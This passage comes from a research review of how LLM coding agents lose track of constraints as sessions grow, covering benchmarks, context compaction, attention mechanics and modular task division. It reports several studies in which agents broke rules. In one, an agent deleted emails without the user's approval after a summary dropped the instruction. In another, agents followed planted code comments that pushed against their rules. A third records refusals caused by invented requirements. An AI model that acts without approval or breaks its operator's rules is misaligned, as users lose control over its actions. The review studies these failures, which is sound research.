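| No bullet points | 73% | 37% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 73% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with a fixed tag | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a session grows longer but keep following requirements. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because compliance fell sharply for only two of the five prohibitions. Both ban formatting that a model would probably use by default in a long technical report. Gamage acknowledges that a requirement may also be easier to keep following because the model's earlier replies contain examples of it.

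Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%, but it also did poorly on the fixed-tag requirement throughout. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules in every run of this version of the test. Compliance therefore often declines as a session grows longer, but it does not always, at least over 25 turns.

### Does the kind of text matter?

To test the effect of extra text, Gamage also gave the agents definitions of 20 cloud tools, totaling about 10,000 tokens. This lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73% to 50%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage compared the definitions with neutral padding of roughly the same length. Length accounted for 38% of the additional failures in Gemini and none in Llama. The rest apparently came from the definitions' content.

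*When Refusals Fail* (2025) likewise reports that the type of padding mattered when the task stayed the same. Text from several other tasks did the most harm and irrelevant text the least. Many agents got worse as the padding grew. Grok 4 Fast, which has an advertised window of 2 million tokens, declined severely between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. Padding did more harm after the instruction, where most new text goes in a coding session, than before it. But these scores measure task success and refusals, so they are only indirect evidence about constraints.

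Longer prompts can also make a model reason less. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18% on average, and longer prompts cut it by half. In a follow-up test on mathematics problems, accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard ones. A model that reasons less might also check fewer of its constraints, but the experiment didn't test this.

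Some late failures occur mostly because the work becomes harder, not because the session is longer. *ProgramDistill* (2026) describes coding tasks that required a series of repairs, each dependent on others. The success rate fell from 83.4% on the shallowest tasks to 23.1% on those eight levels deep, while the median prompt grew from 47,500 to 107,500 tokens. Most of that growth had occurred by level four, but the success rate continued to fall at deeper levels. It also fell with depth among runs with prompts of similar length.

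### When constraints arrive one at a time

In real sessions, the list of constraints usually grows too. When the simulated users in *SEQUOR* gave three constraints at the start, accuracy fell by 38% over 50 turns. When they gave one and added the other two later, it fell by 63%. Accuracy means following all the current constraints at once, so some of the larger fall comes from the growing number of constraints. But even once all three were in force, models did worse if they had received them gradually than if they had received them together.

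*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents in a similar way on 100 software projects, each with a policy file and five to ten user requests. The first request asked for a basic version of the program, and later ones added features. Each request could also introduce new constraints or replace old ones. Each turn had about 13 constraints to check, on things such as naming, file locations, testing and the order of steps.

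Eleven models worked through the projects in Claude Code. Programs and judge agents scored the results, and both agreed with human reviewers on about 92% of a sample. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Per-constraint, turns 1–2 | Per-constraint, turns 5–6 | Per-constraint, turns 9–10 | Joint, turns 1–2 | Joint, turns 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 77.9% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
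| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 72.7% | 67.7% | 14.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.7% | 70.5% | 62.5% | 18.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 67.7% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 62.5% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

All 11 models followed fewer constraints in the last turns than in the first. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro started with almost the same score, but Opus lost 6 points and Gemini lost 23. GLM-5.2 scored highest overall. Some of the researchers work at Zhipu AI, the company that makes GLM-5.2, though the decline appears in every company's models.

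These results can't be attributed to length alone, because the history, the constraints and the program all grew together. The figures for turns 9 and 10 also come only from the longest projects, which may have been harder from the start.

Constraints in the policy file held up better over time than those in the user's messages. Agents read the policy file at the start, so its constraints should have held up worse if compliance depended only on how far back a constraint was. The two sources contained different constraints, so the comparison isn't exact, but distance is evidently not the only influence.

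A 2024 experiment suggests that compliance falls partly because models struggle to find constraints scattered through a conversation. In *MMMT-IF*, Epstein, Yao and colleagues asked three models questions about images in chats of up to 20 turns. Users added as many as six lasting instructions during a chat, such as starting every sentence with the letter S. The share of instructions the models followed fell from 81% at the first turn to 64% at the twentieth.

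The researchers then repeated all the instructions at the end of the prompt, which raised average compliance by 22.3 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 77.1% to 97.4%, even though it had just as many constraints to follow and a slightly longer prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 47.3% to 73.9%, so it still broke about a quarter of the instructions when they were right at the end. The repetition may have helped by adding emphasis as well as making the instructions easier to find.

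### Replaced and withdrawn constraints

When a user writes "use tabs from now on", the earlier instruction to use spaces stays in the session history. Wen and colleagues found that agents followed such replacements less reliably than new constraints, and suggest that the outdated version interferes.

Kutomanov describes a more controlled experiment by Wang and Sun, in which models read a stream of updates and had to report the latest value of each item. Accuracy fell as outdated values accumulated. It also fell when the text stayed the same length but contained more items to track. Llama 4 Maverick scored almost 100% with two items and below 5% with 46.

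*RECAP* (Deshpande, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) studied changing constraints without a growing conversation. Its writing tasks ran for 15 or 20 steps, and each step added, edited or withdrew a constraint. One 20-step schedule had 11 additions, five edits and four withdrawals. In the basic version, each prompt contained only the constraints currently in force.

The study used two Llama models and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. Average compliance was 59.5% for Llama 3.3 70B and 63.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. The study's measure of "collateral damage", the average drop in compliance with constraints that a change did not target, was about 5 points for both models. Twenty net losses of that size would leave almost no compliance, so the measure probably doesn't subtract gains from losses, and some of the damage may be chance variation.

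Deshpande and colleagues then tried five methods of adapting the prompt automatically after each change, but none was significantly better than listing the current constraints. One method, ACE, which keeps a growing set of notes, reduced GPT-OSS-120B's compliance to 45.4%. The notes grew from 187 characters to about 9,000, and the model refused 14% of requests, sometimes because outdated or invented requirements seemed to conflict with current ones. When ACE received the full list of constraints instead of only the latest change, compliance recovered to 61.4%.

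### Comments that argue against a constraint

The text that builds up in a session can also give the agent reasons to break a rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) put a constraint in AGENTS.md and added code comments arguing for the opposite. In one case, the constraint was to pass on raw user records under an authorised agreement, while the comments called for anonymising them.

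The researchers tested three conflicts in both directions: usefulness of data against privacy, convenience against security, and efficiency against security. GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 each received 12 coding requests per run, with ten runs of every version. A program checked the code after each request. In some runs, the researchers left out the comments to see what happened as the session grew without that pressure.

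Violations were rare in most of these unpressured runs. The main exception was an instruction to write passwords directly into the code, which GPT-5 mini and Grok broke more often as the session continued. A second check using a language model to look for deliberate violations did not confirm these, so they may have been accidental. Haiku rarely broke any constraint without pressure.

The comments had a much larger effect. When AGENTS.md told GPT-5 mini to skip a repeated security check to save time, the model's violation rate under pressure rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. When the file told it to pass on raw records, it never violated that instruction without the comments but almost always did with them. The comments had less effect on constraints that favoured privacy or security, which agents mostly kept, although Grok sometimes gave up privacy.

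Pressure was therefore a stronger cause than length in this study. The rise within the pressured runs is harder to interpret because each request could add both another comment and more text. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to add neutral text while keeping the comments constant. Some violations may also be reasonable responses to new information. One comment looked like a legal notice that immediately banned the use of raw records, and many developers would want the agent to stop and ask about it.

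### When a summary leaves the constraint out

When the context window fills up, agent programs commonly replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that Codex does this automatically when the token count crosses a threshold. Codex sends the history to the model with a fixed request for a summary, then warns the user that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

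*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a summary can change an agent's behaviour. The researchers asked an agent based on GPT-OSS-120B to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction at 100,000 tokens, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions.

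The summary kept the constraint in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the constraint was missing (37%). Restating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Losing the constraint therefore explains much of the damage, but restoring it didn't make the agent fully reliable.

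In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed 15 constraints in long histories of chats, tool use and online research. The compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of the constraints on average, though GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in its best setting and 6.7% in its worst. For coding agents, the researchers used 126 constraints that already appeared in GitHub issues, and no method kept more than 28.6% of them. Some survived because the agent had restated them while it worked.

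Summaries lost more constraints when the history was longer. On the tool-use histories, retention reached about 90% at 10,000 tokens but fell as the history grew to 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. Constraints on how the agent should reach its answer were the most likely to be lost. Labelling a constraint as important raised retention, but only from 9% to 22% in one typical comparison.

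Asking for constraints in the summary doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces Codex's compaction prompt, which already asks the model to include constraints and user preferences. Wang and colleagues didn't test that prompt, but with one they wrote specifically to target constraints, retention on the chat histories stayed below 40%. Having a small model compile a separate list of constraints from the user's messages preserved over 90%.

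Where the user puts a constraint also affects whether it survives compaction. Anthropic says Claude Code reloads most of its startup content afterward. According to a guide by claudefa.st, this includes the project's main CLAUDE.md file, but a rule for particular files returns only when Claude next reads a matching file. Instructions from the conversation survive only if the summary includes them. The developer with the database scripts had typed the rule into the chat, so Claude Code would not have reloaded it.

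## What limits inside the model could explain the decline?

In most of the experiments so far, the model broke constraints that were still in its prompt, not ones that a summary had removed, so part of the cause probably lies in how the model processes the text. The usual explanation is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. People often speak of an "attention budget", as if every instruction used up part of a fixed amount.

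The behavioural studies can't show which limits inside the model explain the decline. Harada and colleagues say that they observed the decline but cannot fully explain it, and that researchers need to study what happens inside the models.

### How a model draws on earlier text

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them. In a transformer, the standard design, information moves between tokens only through attention heads, which are small units that work side by side within a layer.

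*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) describes the calculation each head performs. The head multiplies every token's vector by three learned tables of numbers to produce that token's query, key and value. Roughly speaking, the query represents the information needed at the current token, an earlier token's key is what the query is matched against, and its value holds the information it can pass on.

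The head compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token up to that point. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the square root of d, the number of entries in the query. This gives token j a score:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that are all positive and add up to 1:

aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

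The head's output is the average of the values, using these weights:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Suppose an agent is about to write an import statement and its instruction file bans new libraries. An attention head that has learned to connect imports with rules about libraries would give that rule's tokens high scores, so their values would dominate its output. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the current token's vector, processes the result and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's vector determines which token the model is likely to write next. Every head then calculates new weights for the following token.

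### Dilution in a long prompt

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes at least a little weight from the others. Suppose one relevant token has a score Δ higher than K other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is

1 / (1 + K × e^(−Δ))

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) uses the same expression for the minimum weight a head gives the relevant token when every other token scores at least Δ lower. If Δ is 8, that minimum is about 75% of the head's weight with 1,000 other tokens and about 3% with 100,000.

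This does not mean that adding constraints must reduce compliance. Training can produce attention heads with larger gaps between scores, and a gap of 12.6 would restore the 75% weight among 100,000 tokens. Many heads also work in parallel, so a rule that gets little weight in one may get plenty in another.

Fifty rules of 15 tokens each add only 750 tokens. If the prompt already contains 20,000 tokens of code and logs, the weight of a token with a score gap of 8 would fall from 13.0% to 12.6%. Dilution is therefore a more plausible explanation for failures late in a long session than for failures caused by a long list.

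A long list of rules could still matter if an attention head gives all the rules similar scores. If 50 rules shared one head's weight equally, each would get at most 2%. In that case, the effect depends on how well the head distinguishes the rules and very little on the length of the prompt.

### Does it matter where a constraint stands?

An early explanation was where information sits in the prompt. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* that models answered questions best when the fact they needed was at the beginning or end of a long prompt. According to Kutomanov, who reviews this research, accuracy dropped noticeably when the fact was in the middle, even in models built for long prompts.

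For lists of constraints, the evidence on the effect of position is mixed. Jaroslawicz and colleagues had models write reports that included a list of required words, then compared the error rate for the last third of the list with the rate for the first third. With few words, the two rates were almost equal. At 150 to 200 words, models failed noticeably more often on the later words, but above 300 words the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one fell back to between 1.0 and 1.5 for most models. The researchers suggest that this shared pattern reflects a limit in the models' architecture, though they examined only the finished reports.

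Vasileva shuffled the order of constraints in every prompt and found almost no correlation between a constraint's place in the list and compliance (0.029 on average, ignoring direction). Her lists had at most twelve constraints, and Jaroslawicz and colleagues also found little bias in short lists, so the two results are consistent. The direction of the bias also varies between models. Kutomanov describes a test by Li and colleagues in which GPT-4 included the early words on a list more often, while Llama 3 8B included the late ones more often.

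Compliance can also depend on whether the hard instructions come before the easy ones. In *Order Matters*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) gave models seven constraints at a time, sorted by how often models broke them. Llama 3 8B followed 53.3% of the constraints when the easiest came first and 61.0% when the hardest came first. Qwen2.5 7B gained about 5 points from the same change. When users introduced the constraints over several messages, putting the hard ones first raised compliance by roughly 25 points for both Llama 3 8B and 70B.

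The average effect of constraint order combines gains on some types of constraint with losses on others. When the hardest constraints came first, Llama 3 8B's compliance with punctuation rules rose from 23% to 53%, but its compliance with content constraints fell from 81% to 75%. Even with the best order, the model satisfied all seven constraints in only 3.5% of responses, so a bad order explains at most a small part of the failure.

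Zeng and colleagues also estimated how strongly each constraint influenced the output by calculating how sensitive the output was to that part of the prompt. This influence changed with the order of the constraints and correlated with compliance. They did not alter the influence directly, so the correlation doesn't establish that it affects compliance.

### Competition between similar items

*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested whether similar pieces of information interfere with each other. Models read a stream of updates and had to report the latest value of each item. For example, the value of "tools" might change from "plunger" to "ruler" to "hammer".

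With 46 items, accuracy fell steadily as the number of updates per item rose from 3 to 400. The errors make competition a plausible cause. At first, most wrong answers were values that the correct one had just replaced. With more updates, models gave much older values, and eventually values that had never appeared in the prompt. Telling the models to ignore earlier updates barely helped.

The stream's length can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy also fell when the stream stayed at 46 items and the model had to report more of them. The answers did get longer, though, which may have added some errors.

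Interference affected larger models less, but a larger context window made no detectable difference. In an analysis of 30 open models, model size and context window length together explained only 26% of the variation, so other factors account for much of the difference between models.

Wang and Sun conclude that models have a limited capacity to resist interference, similar to human working memory. They inferred this from the models' answers, without examining the models' internals. Their test closely resembles a user replacing an earlier instruction, such as by switching from spaces to tabs. But unrelated rules, such as one about running tests and one about indentation, don't replace each other, so fifty of them need not interfere in this way.

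### Finding the right item but misusing it

Researchers have looked inside models during another memory test, n-back. The model receives a sequence of letters and must decide whether each one matches the letter N places earlier. Models do worse as N grows, even though every letter remains in the prompt.

Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, trained very small transformers on the N-back task. In the simplest model, with one layer and one head, accuracy fell and the attention weights became more spread out as N increased. They proposed that this spread might cause the drop in accuracy. But the evidence is only a correlation, and most of the models with more layers or heads scored above 95%.

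Two years later, Gong tested the idea on 15 ready-made language models, and the results suggested a different limit. The models had 70 million to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), making them much smaller than the strongest models of 2026.

When a model overlooked a true match, its most important heads usually gave the correct place at least as much weight as its neighbours, favouring a neighbour in only 7% to 16% of these errors, depending on N. Another typical mistake was to report a match when the same letter had appeared one place too early or too late. In the 2-back task, a simple classifier using the models' internal activations could tell these false matches from true ones almost perfectly, but the models' own answers separated them only slightly better than chance.

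Gong then changed the models' internal processing and measured the effect on d′, a score that is 0 for guessing and rises as a model separates matches from non-matches more clearly. These are the median changes across models and values of N:

| Change inside the model | Effect on d′ |
|---|---|
| Concentrate the weights of the three most important heads | +0.05 |
| Halve the information about which letters the competing items were | +0.60 |
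| Remove a random part of the activations of the same size | −0.03 |
| Block the useful output of the ten most important heads | −0.93 |

Concentrating attention helped much less than it should have if scattered attention were the main problem. Weakening the competing letters had a large effect, while the random removal had almost none. The largest model, Qwen2.5 14B, improved from 1.60 to 3.38 on 3-back, better than its normal score on the easier 2-back task.

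This is strong causal evidence that competing content can lead a model to the wrong decision even when its attention is on the right item. But the experiment used letters, and nobody has shown that constraints in an instruction file compete in the same way. The method also isn't a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know the correct item before weakening the others.

Poor scores on memory tests can also have simpler causes. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024), by Hu and Lewis, attributes part of the gap between models' n-back scores to differences in how well they understand the task and stick to it. Gong checked for this and found that the answers best fitted a different N from the one assigned in 14 of 90 cases, all in small models with N of at least 4.

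### Is there a limit on tracking?

Vasileva attributes the faster decline of word counts and similar constraints to their need for continuous tracking, which draws on one finite resource. A ban on a letter does not fit this explanation. It applies to every word of the response, yet compliance barely changed as lists grew. It was 47% when the ban was the only constraint and 51% on average across all list lengths. About 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the response, so most of these failures did not come from models gradually losing track.

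Kutomanov describes a more direct test of a shared resource. Mittal gave models a second task of varying difficulty alongside rules about the form of the answer. Harder tasks lowered compliance by 2% to 21%, and by up to 50% for rules that applied at the end of the answer. A formatting rule also interfered with the task, lowering one model's score on school arithmetic from 93% to 27%.

Repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. This is hard to explain if the tasks had simply used up some limited resource in the model, because the repetition added text without reducing the work. It seems more likely that the models could still follow the rule, but it had too little influence on their output at the right moment.

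### Experiments that raise attention to instructions

Attention weights show which tokens a model's heads attend to, but not whether a different attention pattern would have changed the answer. To test that, researchers have to change the attention weights while keeping the prompt the same.

Venkateswaran and Contractor's method, SpotLight, increases the attention a model gives to instructions that the user marks in the prompt. The software measures what share of each attention head's weight goes to the marked tokens. If the share is below a target, which the researchers set at 10%, the software raises those tokens' scores. For example, when the instructions have 2% of the weight, it adds about 1.6 to each token's score, which brings the instructions' share to about 9%.

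Increasing attention to the instructions helped all seven models in the study, which had 3 to 72 billion parameters. On ManyIFEval prompts with ten constraints each, Llama 3.1 8B's per-constraint compliance rose from 59% to 69%, and its joint compliance rose from 16% to 23%. For Qwen2.5 72B, they rose from 65% to 73% and from 21% to 28%. Too little attention to instructions therefore caused some of the failures, but at least seven in ten responses from every model still broke at least one constraint.

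The results are less informative about long lists. Averaged over the seven models, per-constraint compliance rose by about 9 points on prompts with ten constraints and by about 7 points on a similar test with one to three. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests most of the benefit did not depend on the list's length.

SpotLight's benefit was clearer in longer conversations. The researchers began a five-turn conversation with five instructions that applied throughout. Accuracy fell over the conversation by an average of 18.2% without SpotLight and 9.3% with it. This fits the idea that a growing history dilutes attention to the instructions.

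*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, which adds the same amount to the attention score of every instruction token in every head. Adding 2, for instance, multiplies the weight of the instructions relative to the rest of the text by e², or about 7.4. Across 15 tasks, such as adopting a persona or answering truthfully, the method matched or beat the alternatives. Most of the work used Llama 3 8B.

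Both methods can make the output worse if applied too strongly. Guardieiro and colleagues predict that a large boost will make the model miss details of the user's request, because the extra weight has to come from the rest of the prompt. In an example from Venkateswaran and Contractor, an extreme setting made the output incoherent.

These methods also can't test whether constraints take attention from one another. They multiply the weight of every marked token in a head by the same factor, so a rule that had ten times the weight of another in that head still has ten times the weight afterwards.

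### When failing runs pay more attention

Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, found the opposite of what a simple shortage of attention would predict. They collected problems that a model had already solved and turned features of its solutions into constraints. If a solution had used a certain method or number of sentences, the new prompt required the same.

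The models had just shown that they could satisfy these constraints, but many now failed the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still solved 97% of the mathematics problems, 93% of the coding problems and 85% of the questions that required combining several facts. GPT-4.1 mini solved only 51% of its coding problems. For six smaller models tested on mathematics, rewording the problems to the same length without constraints lowered performance less, so the longer prompt doesn't explain most of the loss.

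Qi and colleagues compared attention in successful and failed runs of seven models on mathematics. The models attended more to the constraints in the failed runs, especially towards the end of the response. The researchers suggest that too much attention to the constraints may disrupt the reasoning.

The finding is only a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since a response that has already gone wrong may continue in a way that raises the attention weight on the constraints. The finding also concerns wrong answers to the task, while SpotLight's main tests measured failures to follow instructions. Both results could hold if the constraints and the problem compete for the same attention.

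The experiments also don't show how a model represents many constraints at once. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) reports that models can carry out several tasks together when the prompt mixes examples of each, and that they blend the internal vectors for the separate tasks. Blending might make constraints harder to keep apart, but the paper tested tasks conveyed through examples, so it provides no direct evidence about lists of rules.

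### Training, habits and room to reason

The decline could also come from a lack of practice. Kutomanov cites work on a training set called RECAST, which reported that models stop coping when given more than about ten explicit requirements, and that existing datasets contain no more than ten per example. Training on examples with many more constraints improved the models' ability to follow complex instructions, so part of the limit is a lack of practice that better training can reduce.

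Newer models have improved rapidly on IFScale, which is also evidence against a low limit fixed by the attention formula. However, we can't tell from comparing old and new models whether the gain came from training, size, longer reasoning or changes to attention itself.

The type of training may matter as well as the amount. Qi and colleagues compared models built on the same Qwen2.5 base. When the researchers added constraints, models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, tended to keep more of their ability than models trained to imitate long worked solutions. The researchers call these observations preliminary, and the models also differed in their training data.

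A model can also represent a constraint internally and still follow its usual pattern. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. A classifier using the activations of two open models correctly identified whether the requirement applied 94.5% of the time for Qwen3 14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B.

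The researchers then copied activations from a prompt that stated the requirement into a run where it was only implied. In Qwen3, this multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, it had almost no effect. Information about a constraint can therefore be present in a model without controlling the answer, and this intervention does not work in every model. The study used one hidden requirement at a time, so it helps explain why models break constraints that go against their defaults, but not why they break more constraints when the list is longer.

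*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) describes a similar conflict, in which a word's familiar associations interfere with a new meaning defined in the prompt. Copying activations from a neutral prompt at three positions restored nearly all of the lost preference for the right answer. But the prompts differed only at two of those positions, so copying activations there in an early layer is nearly the same as changing the prompt.

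Models may also need enough reasoning tokens to work through a long list of instructions before they answer. In Harada and colleagues' writing test, o3-mini satisfied all ten constraints much more often at its high reasoning setting than at its low one. A model that writes out its reasoning can restate the constraints and check a draft against them. More reasoning did not help with every problem, though. When Li and colleagues raised the reasoning allowance of four models from 256 tokens to 16,384, the models were still about as likely to assume the hidden requirement when it no longer applied.

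### How literal is the "attention budget"?

In each attention head, at each token, the attention weights add up to 1, so giving more weight to one part of the prompt leaves less for the rest. The steering experiments show that shifting this weight changes the model's behaviour, and they support the idea that a long history can leave too little weight on the instructions.

But every head starts again with a full set of weights at the next token, so following an instruction does not use the budget up. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 separate sets each time. A rule about commit messages needs little weight while the agent is writing a function and more when the agent commits its work. The weight the rule received earlier does not reduce the weight available then. No experiment here has found a fixed amount of attention that each instruction consumes. Kutomanov's "reserve", which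 each added rule partly uses up, is a measure of accuracy, not attention.

The interference tests suggest that outdated or easily confused instructions do more harm than the same number of unrelated ones, though the tests did not cover instruction files. The metaphor can therefore also mislead a developer who wants to shorten a file, because it implies that deleting any line would help equally.

A fairly simple experiment could show how much of the decline comes from a shortage of attention. Researchers would run prompts with 1, 5, 10 and 50 compatible constraints, with and without increasing the model's attention to the instructions. If the increase made compliance fall more slowly as the list grew, a shortage of attention would be part of the cause. If it raised compliance by the same amount at every length, the decline would have to come from something else, such as interference between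 constraints or a lack of training on long lists.

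## Does dividing the work into modules with fewer constraints help?

If an agent follows each rule less reliably because the list is long, a developer can divide the rules among several modules so that each has fewer to follow. In theory, this can greatly improve compliance, but it also creates new opportunities for error because the modules have to pass work and information to each other.

### What each module receives

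Developers divide constraints in five main ways:

| Form of division | Constraints the model receives | Other text it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files by folder | The general file, plus files for the folders it works in | The whole session |
| Skills, loaded on demand | A short description of every skill, plus the full text of those it opens | The whole session |
| Sub-agents | Its own instructions and its assignment | Only what it reads itself |
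| Stages, such as plan, write and review | Those for its stage | What the previous stage hands over |
| Separate checkers | One group of constraints | The finished work |

When a single agent uses folder files and skills, it keeps the whole history, so the rules it loaded for one folder stay in the prompt when it moves to the next. Sub-agents and stages can start without that history. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens on a focused task and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The main agent holds the overall plan and sees only the summary of each sub-agent's work.

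Some systems divide the work both into stages and among sub-agents. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), a main agent runs five stages and gives the small tasks within each stage to new sub-agents. The paper gives three reasons for this design: models do better on small, clearly specified problems, each sub-agent starts with a clean context, and independent tasks can run at the same time. Of these, only the clean context has much to do with the number of constraints.

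Developers can also divide work simply by sending several prompts in sequence. A developer writing for the software company Atlassian split one change to a web page into four prompts: make a menu flexible, put it in a table, adapt it to a new requirement, and correct the test data. Each stage ended with a quick check. The developer reports that the agent ignored fewer tasks this way, but gives no measurements.

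Another argument for division applies even to a very short file. Sarajčić (2026), in *I don't want AGENTS.md*, objects to giving every agent in a repository the same instructions, because the agents have different jobs. A planning agent should question the request, an implementation agent should work from the agreed requirements, and a reviewer should stay independent of the implementer's reasoning. An instruction to change no files suits the reviewer but stops the implementer from working. If the file lists all the exceptions, every agent has to work out which paragraphs apply to it.

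Sarajčić develops Kogen, a tool that gives each role its own instructions, so the argument also supports a product. The argument is a good reason to separate rules that conflict between roles, but it doesn't show that an agent follows compatible rules better when it has fewer of them.

### Forty constraints in one prompt or four

Suppose a project has 40 constraints, and the agent meets each one 99% of the time, independently of the others and regardless of how many there are. It then meets all 40 in 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, of runs. Dividing the project into four modules with ten constraints each doesn't improve this. The agent meets all ten constraints in a given module in 90.4% of runs, and all 40 in 0.904⁴, or 67%, of runs.

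Now add a load effect, so that in a module with k constraints the chance of keeping each one is

p(k) = 0.99 × 0.995^(k−1)

This decline is mild, since with 40 constraints in one prompt the agent still keeps each one 81% of the time, similar to the rates Huang and colleagues measured for coding agents with 25 to 35 rules. But it keeps all 40 in only about 0.03% of runs. With ten constraints per module, it keeps each one 94.6% of the time and all 40 in 11% of runs. Dividing the work therefore makes a fully compliant run about 400 times as likely, though nearly nine runs in ten still break at least one constraint.

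Some rules apply everywhere, such as a ban on new libraries. If 8 of the 40 apply in every module, each module carries those 8 and a quarter of the other 32, which makes 16. The system now has 64 chances to break a rule instead of 40, and joint compliance falls to about 0.4%. Without a load effect, division would even do harm, since 0.99⁶⁴ is only 53%. (This counts a shared rule separately in each module. A single agent that worked through the same four parts might also have several chances to break it.)

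Checking each module and retrying failures changes the result much more. Suppose a perfect checker allows each ten-constraint module up to three tries. A module passes 57.6% of the time on the first try and 92.4% of the time within three, so all four modules pass in 73% of runs. The same checker hardly helps the single prompt, which passes 0.03% of the time on each try and less than 0.1% of the time within three.

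| Assumptions | One prompt | Four modules |
|---|---|---|
| No load effect | 67% | 67% |
| Load effect | 0.03% | 11% |
| Load effect, 8 shared constraints | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| Load effect, checker and three tries | 0.08% | 73% |
| Load effect, 8 shared constraints, checker and three tries | 0.08% | 12% |

Dividing the work therefore helps when there is a load effect, when modules share few constraints, and when something checks each module's work. Checking makes division useful even without a load effect. With three tries for each prompt or module, the single prompt in the first row would reach 96% and the four modules together 99.7%, because a failure means redoing only the module that contains it.

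Retrying helps only if the failures vary from one try to the next. In Tang's tests, Claude Opus used the banned `urllib` library in all nine runs, so three tries would probably not have fixed that. Retrying also depends on a checker to detect failures, and real checkers make mistakes.

Vasileva is only partly right to expect methods that break a prompt into single constraints to work. The expectation rests on failures accumulating one constraint at a time and pairs rarely interfering. If failures only accumulated, the first row of the table would apply, and division alone would change nothing. Independence does help a system that checks each constraint and repairs the failures, because repairing one is then unlikely to break another.

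### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested an extreme form of division and checking. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

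Each call to GPT-4.1 mini covered one move. The prompt contained the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the position that followed. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these often meant that the model was confused. It then kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

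1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

Suppose the model is wrong once in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it would make about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. With k = 3, the chance of an error on any move would fall to about one in a billion, so the whole solution would be correct 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made every move correctly.

Small steps made the voting affordable. The more moves an answer contains, the less likely two answers are to match exactly, so the expected cost of a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

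The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, every step needed the same few facts, and software could tell at once whether two answers agreed. In coding, by contrast, two correct versions of a function rarely match word for word, and nobody gives the agent a list of the exact steps in advance. The experiment shows that tiny modules can be extremely reliable when a system corrects their errors, but it did not vary the number of constraints.

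### The same work, whole and divided

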